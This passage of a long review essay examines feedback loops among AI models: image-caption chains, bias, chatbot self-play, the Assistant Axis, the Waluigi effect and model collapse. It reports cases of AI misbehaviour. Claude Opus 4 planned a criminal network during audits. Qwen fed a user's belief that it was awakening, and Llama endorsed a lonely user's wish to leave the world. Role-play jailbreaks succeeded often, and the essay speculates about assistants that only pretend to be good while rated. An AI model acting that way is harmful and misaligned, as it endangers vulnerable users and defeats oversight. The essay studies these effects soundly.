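Some of the 12 groups are also broad. One covers sports and action, another domestic scenes and food, and another landscapes and animals. An ordinary photo library might have similar sections. The paper's claim that all runs reached nearly identical pictures is therefore too strong, although a lone tree and a room with three tall windows did recur across unrelated runs. Sorting the starting prompts or a random sample of web captions the same way would show how much variety the loops lost.

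These loops also had some steering. LLaVA is a post-trained model, and its instruction asked for a description "in vivid, artistic terms" of no more than 50 words. Repeating that request 100 times might be expected to produce storms, cathedrals and palaces. A request to list the objects in the picture might have produced different results. The team did vary the models, running each of the 16 combinations of four image generators and four describers 40 times. The describer accounted for about 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per step, and the generator for only 0.2%. The final pictures again fell into clusters of generic scenes, with slight differences between combinations.

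In some runs of 1,000 rounds, the team saw the motif from round 100 continue, but they also mention occasional transitions. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a news item about the study, the pictures sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif after several hundred rounds. This suggests that a loop can leave a motif even after staying on it for a long time. The team did not analyse these runs systematically, so it is unclear how often the switches happen.

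None of the 12 groups is violent or sexual, and the prime minister's run moved away from war toward interior decoration. But Hintze and colleagues didn't score the pictures for harm, and rare unsafe images would not form their own group. Their study supports the third claim, a drift toward the generic, and found no sign of a drift toward harm.

### Who appears after one round

A picture can be harmless and still misrepresent people. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) examines who appears when one model describes a photograph of a person and another draws a new picture from the description. A newer version of LLaVA wrote the descriptions, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew the pictures. The photographs came from PHASE, which shows people in everyday scenes, and RAF-DB, which consists of faces. The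 researchers instructed LLaVA to describe only the person's activity or emotion, in at most 50 to 60 words.

| Photographs | People shown | Share in originals | Share in new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHASE, dance and music | Younger | 33% | 86% |
| PHASE, dance and music | Female | 23% | 66% |
| PHASE, sports | Female | 9% | 20% |
| RAF-DB, happiness | Female | 59% | 92% |
| RAF-DB, happiness | Asian | 16% | 0.7% |
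| RAF-DB, happiness | Black | 8% | 20% |
| RAF-DB, disgust | White | 84% | 99% |

The people in the pictures generally became younger, and the share of women rose in the pictures of emotions. Dogan and colleagues connect this rise with the stereotype that women are more emotional. But the share of women also roughly doubled in the pictures of sports, which people associate with men, so the results don't simply show stereotypes growing stronger.

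Such large changes can happen in one round because most of the descriptions referred to "a person" or "they" and seldom mentioned age or ethnicity. Stable Diffusion still had to draw someone of a particular age, sex and ethnicity, so the new pictures mostly reflect the kind of person it draws when the prompt doesn't specify these attributes. Asking LLaVA to include them in its descriptions would presumably remove much of the change.

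Part of the change could also come from the labelling. The photographs had labels from their collections, whereas a LLaVA model labelled the new pictures because there were too many for people to check. If that model tends to assign lower ages than human labellers do, the people in the pictures would seem to get younger even if they hadn't. Labelling the originals with the same model would have separated the two effects.

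Dogan and colleagues write about drift over repeated exchanges, but they used a single round in their large experiments after finding that consecutive rounds produced very similar content. Like the summaries of the flight to Australia, these pictures changed mainly when the first description left out information. The data can't show whether the proportions would keep changing over 100 rounds or stay where they were after one.

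### Why chains lose their starting point

Cognitive scientists had a theory of such chains well before anyone built one from language models. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, considered people who learn a language from others who once learned it the same way. They call this process iterated learning. Each learner begins with a prior P(h), the probability they give to each possible language h before hearing any of it. After hearing some sentences d, they update it by Bayes' rule:

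P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

In the simplest version, the learner picks a language with this probability and produces sentences from it, and the next learner starts from those sentences. As the chain continues, the probability of each language approaches its prior probability, whatever language the chain began with. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that the information passed along eventually mirrors the learners' minds.

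The reason takes two lines of algebra. Suppose that the languages at some point in the chain already follow the prior. The sentences then have the overall distribution P(d), and the next learner picks language h′ with probability

Σ_d P(h′ | d) · P(d) = P(h′)

Therefore, if the languages at one step are distributed according to the prior, the languages at the next step are too. A chain that starts from a different distribution moves toward the prior, as long as any language can eventually lead to any other.

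Suppose a model's prior for pictures is 80% landscapes and 20% crowds, and descriptions name the right one 90% of the time. A chain that starts with a crowd has a 37% chance of showing a landscape after one round, 57% after two and 68% after three, and the chance keeps approaching 80%. These numbers fit the same kind of straight line that Perez and colleagues used, with intercept I = 0.374 and slope s = 0.532. The attractor's position, I / (1 − s), is 0.8, which in this example equals the prior probability of a landscape. Less accurate descriptions would bring the chain there faster but wouldn't change the attractor's position.

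Experiments with people support the theory. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007), participants learned how one quantity depends on another from the answers of earlier participants. Whichever relationship the first person saw, the chains converged on what people find easiest to learn, typically a straight line that slopes upward. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains in which unpredictable variation gradually disappeared from an artificial language, even though each learner had only a weak bias against it.

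Perez and colleagues avoid this framework, partly because they doubt that language models have priors in the sense that people do. That doubt is reasonable, but the theory doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose an image generator draws pictures with exactly the probabilities P(picture | caption) in the training data, and a describer writes captions with the probabilities P(caption | picture) in the same data. Alternating between the two is a form of Gibbs sampling. It converges to the distribution of the training data, provided that the loop can reach every part of that distribution, so the training data plays the role of the prior.

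This result implies that the outputs of a loop of well-matched models will stop depending on the starting input but will stay varied. In the example, a fifth of the pictures would still show crowds after 1,000 rounds. A loop that settles into a few motifs must have another cause, possibly a preference for likely outputs. If descriptions were right only 70% of the time, a picture described as a crowd would have a 63% chance of being a landscape. A generator that always drew the more probable picture would then draw a landscape every time, and crowds would never return.

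Guidance narrows an image generator's output in much the same way. Hintze and colleagues kept guidance at the common setting of 7.5 in their main experiment while they varied LLaVA's temperature, so their finding that temperature made little difference only weakly supports their suggestion of "deep architectural constraints". Hintze also told Scimex that the convergence comes largely from the data, because what the training images have in common is whatever people photograph. That explanation is more plausible, but guidance and the request for artistic language could each narrow the results further. Repeating the loop with lower guidance and a plainer request would separate these causes without training a new model.

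The same reasoning applies to harm. A chain that starts with abuse should settle at the model's usual rate of harmful output, and a polite one could rise to that rate. Where the rate is low, as it seems to be for the text models that Perez and colleagues tested, chains will appear to remove harmful content. But a model that often draws nudity when a caption mentions a woman or a body could add nudity as the chain continues. The four generators that Hintze and colleagues used included Stable Diffusion 1.5, which predates the filtering of training images. Their code is public, so other researchers could rerun those loops and count the nude images at each step.

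## Chatbots left to talk to each other

In the chains that Perez and colleagues ran, a model saw only the latest text, but in a conversation it sees everything both speakers have written, so one odd remark can affect every later reply. Researchers study this through self-play, in which two copies of the same model write to each other. Post-training still shapes what each copy writes, but no human guides the conversation. If chatbots had a hidden tendency toward abuse, self-play should have a good chance of revealing it.

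### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it had tested its new model. In the self-play tests, researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other, starting from open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic writing. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji, or empty space standing for silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training.

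The 90–100% figure is for talk about consciousness. Anthropic says only that "most" conversations reached the spiritual themes. However, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an online note on possible explanations, gives about 100% for the whole progression.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and "love" appeared in 95% of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, about 90% of the spirals in all 200. That conversation is more like the repetitive loops that Kwon and Zou recorded than like spiritual writing.

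When the researchers let the copies end the conversation, the copies usually ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had typically not reached the spiritual stage. The later stages therefore seem to depend on the copies having to continue, perhaps because two polite speakers with no task run out of things to say except thanks.

Some conversations that began with harmful requests also ended in the bliss state. In Anthropic's automated audits, another model gives Claude a task or role, which may be harmful, and tries to elicit bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4 entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these audits. In one published example, it planned a criminal network with darknet nodes and laundered cryptocurrency before moving on to Buddhist terms and a poem about a gateless gate.

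The 13% covers harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, so it isn't the share of harmful conversations that turned spiritual. It also doesn't show what happened in the other 87%, some of which may have stayed harmful throughout. However, Anthropic reports no other comparable state, so its tests found no hostile attractor.

Later Claude models appear to show less of the pattern. *Section 5*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model showed less spiritual behaviour in Anthropic's automated audit than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did. That audit used simulated users, so the result can't be compared directly with the 2025 conversations between two copies of the same model.

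### Different models end in different places

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tested whether other models have endpoints of their own. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics with models from six companies. In most debates, one speaker had to support a statement and the other oppose it. They compared the meaning of replies using vectors like those of Hintze and colleagues, after subtracting each topic's average vector so that the subject of the debate would not dominate.

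When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started in a shared region and then separated, each model moving toward its own. Ko and Geiping measure the separation by dividing the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model passes. But the score can't be lower than 1. If W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two models and D is the distance between their centres, the score is

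S = 1 + W_B / W_A + D² / W_A

Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Half of the published scores are below 2, so they do little to support the claim.

Two other tests provide better evidence. Ko and Geiping repeated some of the conversations with different random seeds, and the models returned to similar regions. They also replaced the supporter and opposer with two neutral "discussants", and the models still separated. The assigned roles alone therefore don't explain the endpoints, although this version still gave the models a controversial topic.

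The endpoints differ in style between models. A judge model rated Claude Haiku 4.5 highest for commenting on the conversation itself (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the next model, Qwen 3.5). It rated xAI's Grok 4.1 as the most negative and least agreeable, and Nvidia's Nemotron as intense but quick to agree. Ko and Geiping did not measure toxicity, and negativity in a debate is not the same as abuse.

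Pairing different models brought their endpoints closer by an average of 23.6%, ranging from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Each model's movement was measured on a scale from 0 (where it ends up when talking to itself) to 1 (where its partner ends up when talking to itself). Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Chance probably inflates these values somewhat, because if a self-play conversation happened to end unusually far from the partner's, almost any new one would look closer. But the judge's ratings also show influence, since models commented on the conversation more when talking with Claude Haiku than with their own copies.

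One hostile model could therefore make a group more hostile, or it could become less hostile itself, depending on which models adapt to the others' style, so one model's style is not enough to predict the outcome.

### Which models reach the spiritual stage

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models in a setup closer to Anthropic's. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and a prompt that offered complete freedom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted each stretch of conversation into one of six phases, the last two of which are spiritual or symbolic.

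| Model | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Spiritual phases within the first half |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Spiritual phases within the first half |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Spiritual phases within the first half |
| Qwen3 235B | Spiritual phases within the first half |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mostly earlier phases |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Mostly earlier phases |
| Grok 4.3 | Mostly earlier phases |

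The pattern is therefore neither specific to Anthropic nor universal. Two Claude models from the same generation gave different results, so something in their training or size must matter. The results for Claude Haiku and Grok also fit the styles that Ko and Geiping found, since a model that keeps commenting on the conversation or disagreeing seems less likely to join an exchange of blessings.

The prompt and the judge may have made the spiritual endings look more common. The prompt asked the models to "engage authentically" and explore whatever "calls to you", which is close to the language of a spiritual retreat. Sonnet 4.5 also judged its own conversations as well as the others, using phases that earlier work had devised to describe spiritual bliss. A judge without a list of phases might describe some of the endings differently.

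Lopez-Sola and colleagues also checked whether long conversations made the models more willing to do harm. They placed each finished conversation before 300 requests for dangerous scientific information. The two Claude models already answered nearly all of these safely. The other five gave safe answers more often after a conversation than without one, though the improvement for GPT-4.1 nano was marginal. Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless questions, so some of its improvement may be due to general caution.

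None of the five models became more harmful after talking to itself. Safety improved more after conversations that reached the spiritual phases, but the spiritual content may have had little to do with it. Those conversations came mostly from different models than the others did, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation that opened with an arithmetic problem also led to safer answers.

To explain why two chatbots become so effusive, Ko and Geiping cite the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion that each copy reflects a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If each message were 5% warmer than the one before, the 60th would be about 18 times as warm as the first. This explains escalating thanks well, but self-play does not amplify everything. When the neutral discussants rated their own opinions after each turn, they settled at different positions for different models instead of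 becoming steadily more extreme. Perhaps warmth grows because post-training rewards it. Scoring the warmth of each message from base and post-trained versions of the same model would test this.

### When a chatbot leaves its assistant role

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks inside three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, for signs that a conversation is changing how they behave. As a model writes, its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues averaged these while each model answered questions as itself, and again while it played up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They then subtracted the character average from the ordinary assistant average to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual role.

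The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each type of subject. Coding and writing help kept the models near their usual role. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models away from it, even though the simulated users weren't trying to break any rules.

The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position depends more on the latest message than on the previous reply's position. If they are right, much of the movement comes from users gradually writing more personal or probing messages, and a practical question could reverse it. The two influences are hard to separate, however, because each user message also responds to the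 model's last reply.

Models that move further from the assistant role tend to give more harmful answers, but not always. To measure the connection, the researchers asked the models to play a character, then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The distance from the assistant role after the first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful answers to the second question, so it accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also matters a good deal. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant role, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Replies close to the assistant role were very rarely followed by harmful answers.

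These numbers come from deliberately harmful questions, so they do not measure how often an ordinary conversation turns harmful. The only evidence on ordinary conversations comes from case studies, which the researchers designed to bring out worrying behaviour. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that it was awakening, even after the user mentioned that family members were worried. In another, Llama became a devoted companion to a lonely user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

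The case studies are the best evidence so far of a conversation drifting toward harm. A toxicity classifier would probably miss the danger because the replies are warm and supportive. As in the bliss conversations, the replies grow more intimate and include claims of a special bond. This looks silly between two copies of Claude, but a distressed person may act on it.

To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used "activation capping". If h is the list of activations, v the direction of the axis (with length 1) and τ the lowest position allowed, the program replaces h with

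h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the program adds 2 units in the assistant's direction to reach 5. The researchers set τ at roughly the assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that asked the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. It did not lower overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third succeeding. The researchers chose the settings partly for their results on these prompts, so the reduction may be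 smaller on new ones. When they replayed the case studies with capping, the models suggested contact with other people instead of encouraging isolation. But the replays kept the users' original messages, so they don't show how a real user would have reacted to the new replies.

Lu and colleagues also found that pushing models far from the assistant role often produced mystical, theatrical prose. This drift might explain spiritual bliss, since two copies of Claude with no task soon discuss their own consciousness, one of the subjects that moved the studied models furthest from the assistant role. The link is only a guess, because the team did not measure Claude's activations or run self-play.

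### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo (2023) argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that a good assistant is likely to turn bad and stay bad. The argument treats a language model as writing a story in which the assistant's character is not yet settled. A polite, obedient assistant could be sincere or a rebel who is pretending. Nardo calls the good character a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after two Nintendo characters.

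The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a model to have some property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. Nardo's reasons are that rules often appear in texts where someone breaks them, that stories with a kind hero often have a cruel villain, and that specifying a character's traits takes a lot of information but reversing them takes very little more.

Nardo then makes a stronger claim, which *thoughts on the waluigi effect* treats separately and calls the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture". Nardo argues that bad characters are attractors, and that a long enough conversation will end with one. A single hostile line can rule out the sincere character, who would not write it, but pretenders also write polite lines, so a polite line can't rule out the pretender.

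The results from the Assistant Axis give some reason to doubt the simplest form of the effect, in which the assistant's opposite is a villain. When Lu and colleagues pushed models away from the assistant, they got people with invented careers, nonhuman entities and mystics rather than villains, and role-playing prompts became only slightly better at eliciting harm. Cruelty may lie along some other direction, which this test would miss.

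### How one hostile line changes the odds

Bayes' rule makes the argument about collapse precise. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to the character being bad, which we can call its suspicion. After each new line, the odds change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(line | bad) / P(line | good)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a character is bad. A bad character writes a hostile line 10% of the time, and a good character does so 0.01% of the time, so a bad character is 1,000 times more likely to write one. A single hostile line therefore raises the odds that the character is bad from 1/99 to 1,000/99, which is a probability of about 91%.

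The bad character produces a benign line 90% of the time and the good one almost 100% of the time, so each benign line multiplies the odds that the character is bad by about 0.9. The probability that it is bad falls to 78% after ten benign lines, 50% after 22 and 1% after 66. Nardo is right that the evidence is lopsided, but enough benign lines can undo the change.

Fiction has good characters who pretend to be bad, such as undercover police officers, so a good character can write a hostile line. If it couldn't, the change would be permanent. The change would also be permanent if the bad character never slipped again, but a character who never slips does no visible harm.

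### Why suspicion should not rise on average

These odds show what a hostile line does, but not how often a model writes one when left alone. The following argument is reasoning, not an experimental finding. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities for the characters and their lines are correct, and it samples each line x from those probabilities. Its average suspicion after the next line is

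Σₓ P(x) · P(bad | x) = Σₓ P(x | bad) · P(bad) = P(bad)

The average suspicion therefore stays the same. In the example, the model writes a hostile line about 0.11% of the time, which raises its suspicion to 91%. The rest of the time it writes a benign line, which lowers its suspicion to 0.9%. The weighted average of the two is exactly 1%, the starting level.

The same holds at every later line, so the average remains 1% after a thousand lines. The chance that suspicion reaches 91% is at most 1/91, or about 1.1%, however long the conversation runs. If the chance were higher, those conversations alone would push the average above 1%.

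Given enough lines, about 99% of individual conversations settle on the good character and 1% on the bad one. Someone who collected only conversations with a hostile line would mostly see characters that stayed bad. Nardo's main evidence was a collection of this kind, made up of published examples in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and stayed rude.

A steady trend toward bad characters would therefore need some departure from calibrated sampling.

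One possibility is that the model's probabilities are wrong. For example, the echoing of toxic prompts that Du and colleagues found would make hostility last longer. A limited memory could also have this effect. Suppose a model can use only the last ten lines, a good character is always benign, and a bad one is benign half the time until its first hostile line and always hostile after that. Ten benign lines reduce the probability that the character is bad from 1% to about 1 in 100,000, but it can't fall further because the model can't use older lines. Eventually a hostile line appears, and every line after it is hostile. In this example, the first hostile line would take about 200,000 lines on average to appear, so the effect hardly matters in practice.

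The decoding method can make lasting hostility more or less likely. In the main example, nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.9, applied to whole lines for simplicity, would never choose a hostile line. If a user supplied one, the suspicion would always return to 1% after 66 benign lines. But if bad characters were hostile 90% of the time, a program that always chose the most likely line would stay hostile forever after the user's hostile line.

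Post-training deliberately changes the probabilities, so the argument doesn't apply to assistants such as Claude. Nardo thinks that training on human ratings wouldn't remove pretenders, because they behave well while people are rating them. This concern is reasonable for a perfect pretender, but raters would reward the sincere character at least as much, so it doesn't explain why the share of pretenders would grow.

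### Conversations that turned back

According to the collapse conjecture, a model rarely recovers once it has behaved badly. One of Lu and colleagues' case studies tests this fairly directly, because the earlier bad behaviour remained in the conversation. A prompt told Qwen to play a broker who sold inside information, and Qwen answered several unethical questions in that role. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen's activations returned to the usual assistant range, and in half of the repeated runs it refused the next harmful request, for help getting a fake passport.

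This is a single conversation, and Qwen still complied half the time. Nardo could also reply that a polite answer might come from a pretender. But the conjecture would then need some other sign to tell a pretender from a sincere assistant, such as a higher rate of harmful answers later on. Measuring that rate after different numbers of ordinary questions would show how quickly a model recovers.

Testing the calibration argument would require base models, because all the conversations here used post-trained ones. Researchers could start thousands of dialogues between a user and an assistant, let a base model write both sides at temperature 1, and count hostile lines at each turn. If the conjecture were right, the share of hostile dialogues would keep rising toward 100%, but if the model were close to calibrated, it would level off near the rate at which such dialogues turn hostile in the training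 data.

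## Models trained on the output of earlier models

In the loops described so far, the models never changed. Outside the laboratory, people publish model output on the web, and developers collect it to train the next model. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes how models can degrade when this happens over several generations. They first lose the rare content in their data ("early model collapse"). Later their output narrows until it has little in common with the original data ("late model collapse").

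### A small language model retrained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a base model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. Then they cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations became the training data for the next model, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

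When no original text was kept, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. This is much worse than 34 but still better than 115, so models can learn a good deal from machine-written text. When every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. However, those models also trained for twice as long, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

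In response to one prompt about English church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about church architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations' output became more uniform, with more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but it also became more mistaken, with more text that the first model would almost never have written.

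The decoding method makes these results hard to interpret. The team used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, and Holtzman and colleagues had found that such searches produce bland, repetitive text. Each training set was therefore blander than ordinary samples from the model that generated it. Penalising repetition made the results worse, roughly doubling the perplexity. Sampling at temperature 1 would have been a cleaner test.

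### Why variety shrinks

Collapse can happen without any special decoding method. Suppose a model learns the distribution of a single quantity, such as people's heights, by fitting a normal distribution to M measurements. It uses maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. Each later model does the same with M numbers drawn from the model before it.

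The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean x̄. If the true mean is μ, then

(1/M) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/M) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right equals the true variance σ², and the second equals σ²/M. The expected variance therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M per generation, and after n generations it is

σ² · (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

With M = 100, about 37% is left after 100 generations and under 1% after 500.

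Each fit also moves the mean, and the expected square of that move equals the variance lost in the fit. After 100 generations, the mean's expected squared error is 63% of σ². The mean is as likely to have moved up as down.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant because a few runs with enormous variance offset the many with hardly any. Similarly, if a quantity is equally likely to rise or fall by 50% at each step, its average stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave it at 75% of its starting value.

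Rare kinds of text can disappear when a model is trained on a sample of an earlier model's output. If a kind makes up a share q of documents, the chance that a sample of M documents contains none of it is (1 − q)ᴹ. A sample of 100 will almost certainly include a kind that makes up 10% of the data, but it will miss a kind that makes up 1% about 37% of the time. Once a kind is missing, a model that only copies the shares in its training data can't bring it back. The rarest facts can be lost even from a bigger dataset, because a fact that appears in one of M documents has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next M, however large M is.

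This process works the same way whether or not the rare documents are harmful. Their expected share of the next sample equals their current share, so their average share over many runs never changes. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this setting every run eventually ends with a single kind of text, and that the chance of ending with a given kind equals its original share. If 1% of the original documents were abusive, 1% of runs would end with only abusive documents and the other 99% with none.

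For common kinds of text, sampling error alone acts far too slowly to matter. With a billion documents per generation, losing half the variance would take about 700 million generations. If a large model degrades noticeably after a few generations, the cause is more likely to be imperfect learning, the decoding method, or someone's choice of which outputs to keep.

### Adding new data without deleting the old

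Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the old web doesn't disappear when new text arrives. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each generation started from scratch and learned either from the previous model's stories alone or from all the stories so far, including the originals.

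Replacing the data raised the loss on held-out original stories for every model. The loss rose faster at temperature 0.3, but it also rose at temperature 1, so beam search can't be the only cause of collapse. By the eighth generation, one model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. Because accumulation also gives each model more training data, the team tried replacing the data with ever larger sets of purely synthetic stories. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

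The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment compares original data with later data rather than human writing with machine writing. Accumulation worked less well with pictures of faces. Replacing the pictures eventually produced a model that drew only one face. Accumulating them preserved major differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared, which looks like early collapse.

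The Gaussian case shows why accumulation helps. At generation k the pool holds kM numbers, and the newest M are only a 1/k share of it. An error in their mean moves the pooled mean by 1/k as much, and the variance lost depends on the square of that move. The expected variance therefore shrinks at generation k by a factor of only

1 − 1/(k²M)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so all later generations together remove less variance than the first. With M = 100, about 98% of the variance is never lost. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a matching result for linear regression. After n generations, the test error is n times that of the first model if each dataset replaces the last, but never more than about 1.64 times if the data accumulate.

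Training on all the accumulated data gets more expensive with each generation. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, therefore let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a subset of fixed size. Performance declined slowly, so accumulating data is less effective at preventing decline when a developer has a fixed budget.

### How much human data is enough

The same Gaussian calculation can compare several ways of choosing the data, each starting from 100 real numbers.

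| Data for each new fit | Expected variance left after 100 generations | Left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the last model | 37% | 0% |
| Only the last model's numbers, but 100 more each time | 95% | 0% |
| 90 numbers from the last model and 10 new real ones | 95% | 95% |
| All numbers so far, with 100 added each time | 98% | 98% |

Adding new real numbers keeps moving the mean back toward its true value, so the error stops growing. If ten in every hundred numbers are real, nearly all the variance remains, which fits the small loss when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of their articles. About 66% of the variance would remain with one real number in every hundred.

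Theorists disagree about whether the share of real data can safely shrink toward zero. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that it can for Gaussian data if it shrinks slowly enough, although learning slows as the share falls. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share always fails in the long run. The two proofs presumably make different assumptions, perhaps about how much data each generation receives. The amount of data can matter a lot. In the table's last row, only 1% of the numbers are real by the hundredth generation, yet 98% of the variance remains.

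According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that training data that is only 0.1% synthetic can be enough to stop a model from improving. This could be true without being a disaster. For example, if 0.1% of the numbers in a dataset come from a source whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation, the estimated mean will be off by 0.001 standard deviations however large the dataset is. Ordinary sampling error is larger than this with fewer than about a million numbers, so more data stops helping only beyond that point.

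Such a model has stopped improving, but it isn't getting worse with each generation. Some researchers would still call this collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the word whenever a model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data, even if its error stays bounded.

### AI text on the web

The web already contains far more than 0.1% machine-written text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They applied AI detectors to 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. It ranges from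 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked, so a developer who favours prominent sites will collect less AI text.

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English web pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35% of new pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Those pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. They were also much more positive in tone, with an average positivity score of 0.70 compared with 0.34.

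In months with more AI text, pages were also more similar to one another and more positive in tone. These correlations (0.47 and 0.56) are only suggestive, because anything else that changed steadily after 2022 would produce them too. The team found no significant link between AI text and false statements or uniformity of style. But with only 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The pages' subject matter may also partly explain the positive tone, since a shop's website is usually more upbeat than a news report.

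These surveys describe the data that future models may learn from, not the models themselves. It is also unsettled whether text from many different models is as risky to train on as one model's own output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Schaffelder and Gatt that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than relying on many.

### What selection adds

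The calculations so far assume that the next model learns from a random sample of outputs. In practice people publish the outputs they like, and developers filter what they collect. Suppose an output x has a chance w(x) of being kept. A model that learns the kept outputs perfectly will have the distribution

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) · w(x)

After n generations, the factor is w(x)ⁿ. Unlike sampling error, selection has a direction, and it compounds.

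If 1% of a model's outputs are sensational and people are twice as likely to keep those for training the next model, the odds of sensational output double with each generation and its share reaches 56% after seven. If people are half as likely to keep them, the share falls below 0.01%. Adding human text limits the change but may not prevent it. If half of every training set were human-written, and 1% of that human text were sensational, sensational content would settle at about 7% of the training set. If only a tenth were human-written, it would settle at about 80%.

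*Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) cites the positions that using synthetic data at scale requires verification and that human curation makes models optimise for human preferences. The second is reassuring only if people prefer good content. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Qiao and colleagues, who found that biased selection can speed up collapse.

A verifier is a program that checks outputs, for example by running code against tests. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are wrong and the tests catch nine in ten of those. Only 2.4% of the accepted programs are wrong, so a new model trained on them could be much more accurate. But the remaining mistakes are the kinds that the tests miss, so running the same tests again would not remove them. A verifier also can't restore programs that the model no longer writes. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse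 in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tries to preserve variety by adding noise, because its analysis treats collapse as synthetic data becoming too concentrated.

### Bias across five generations

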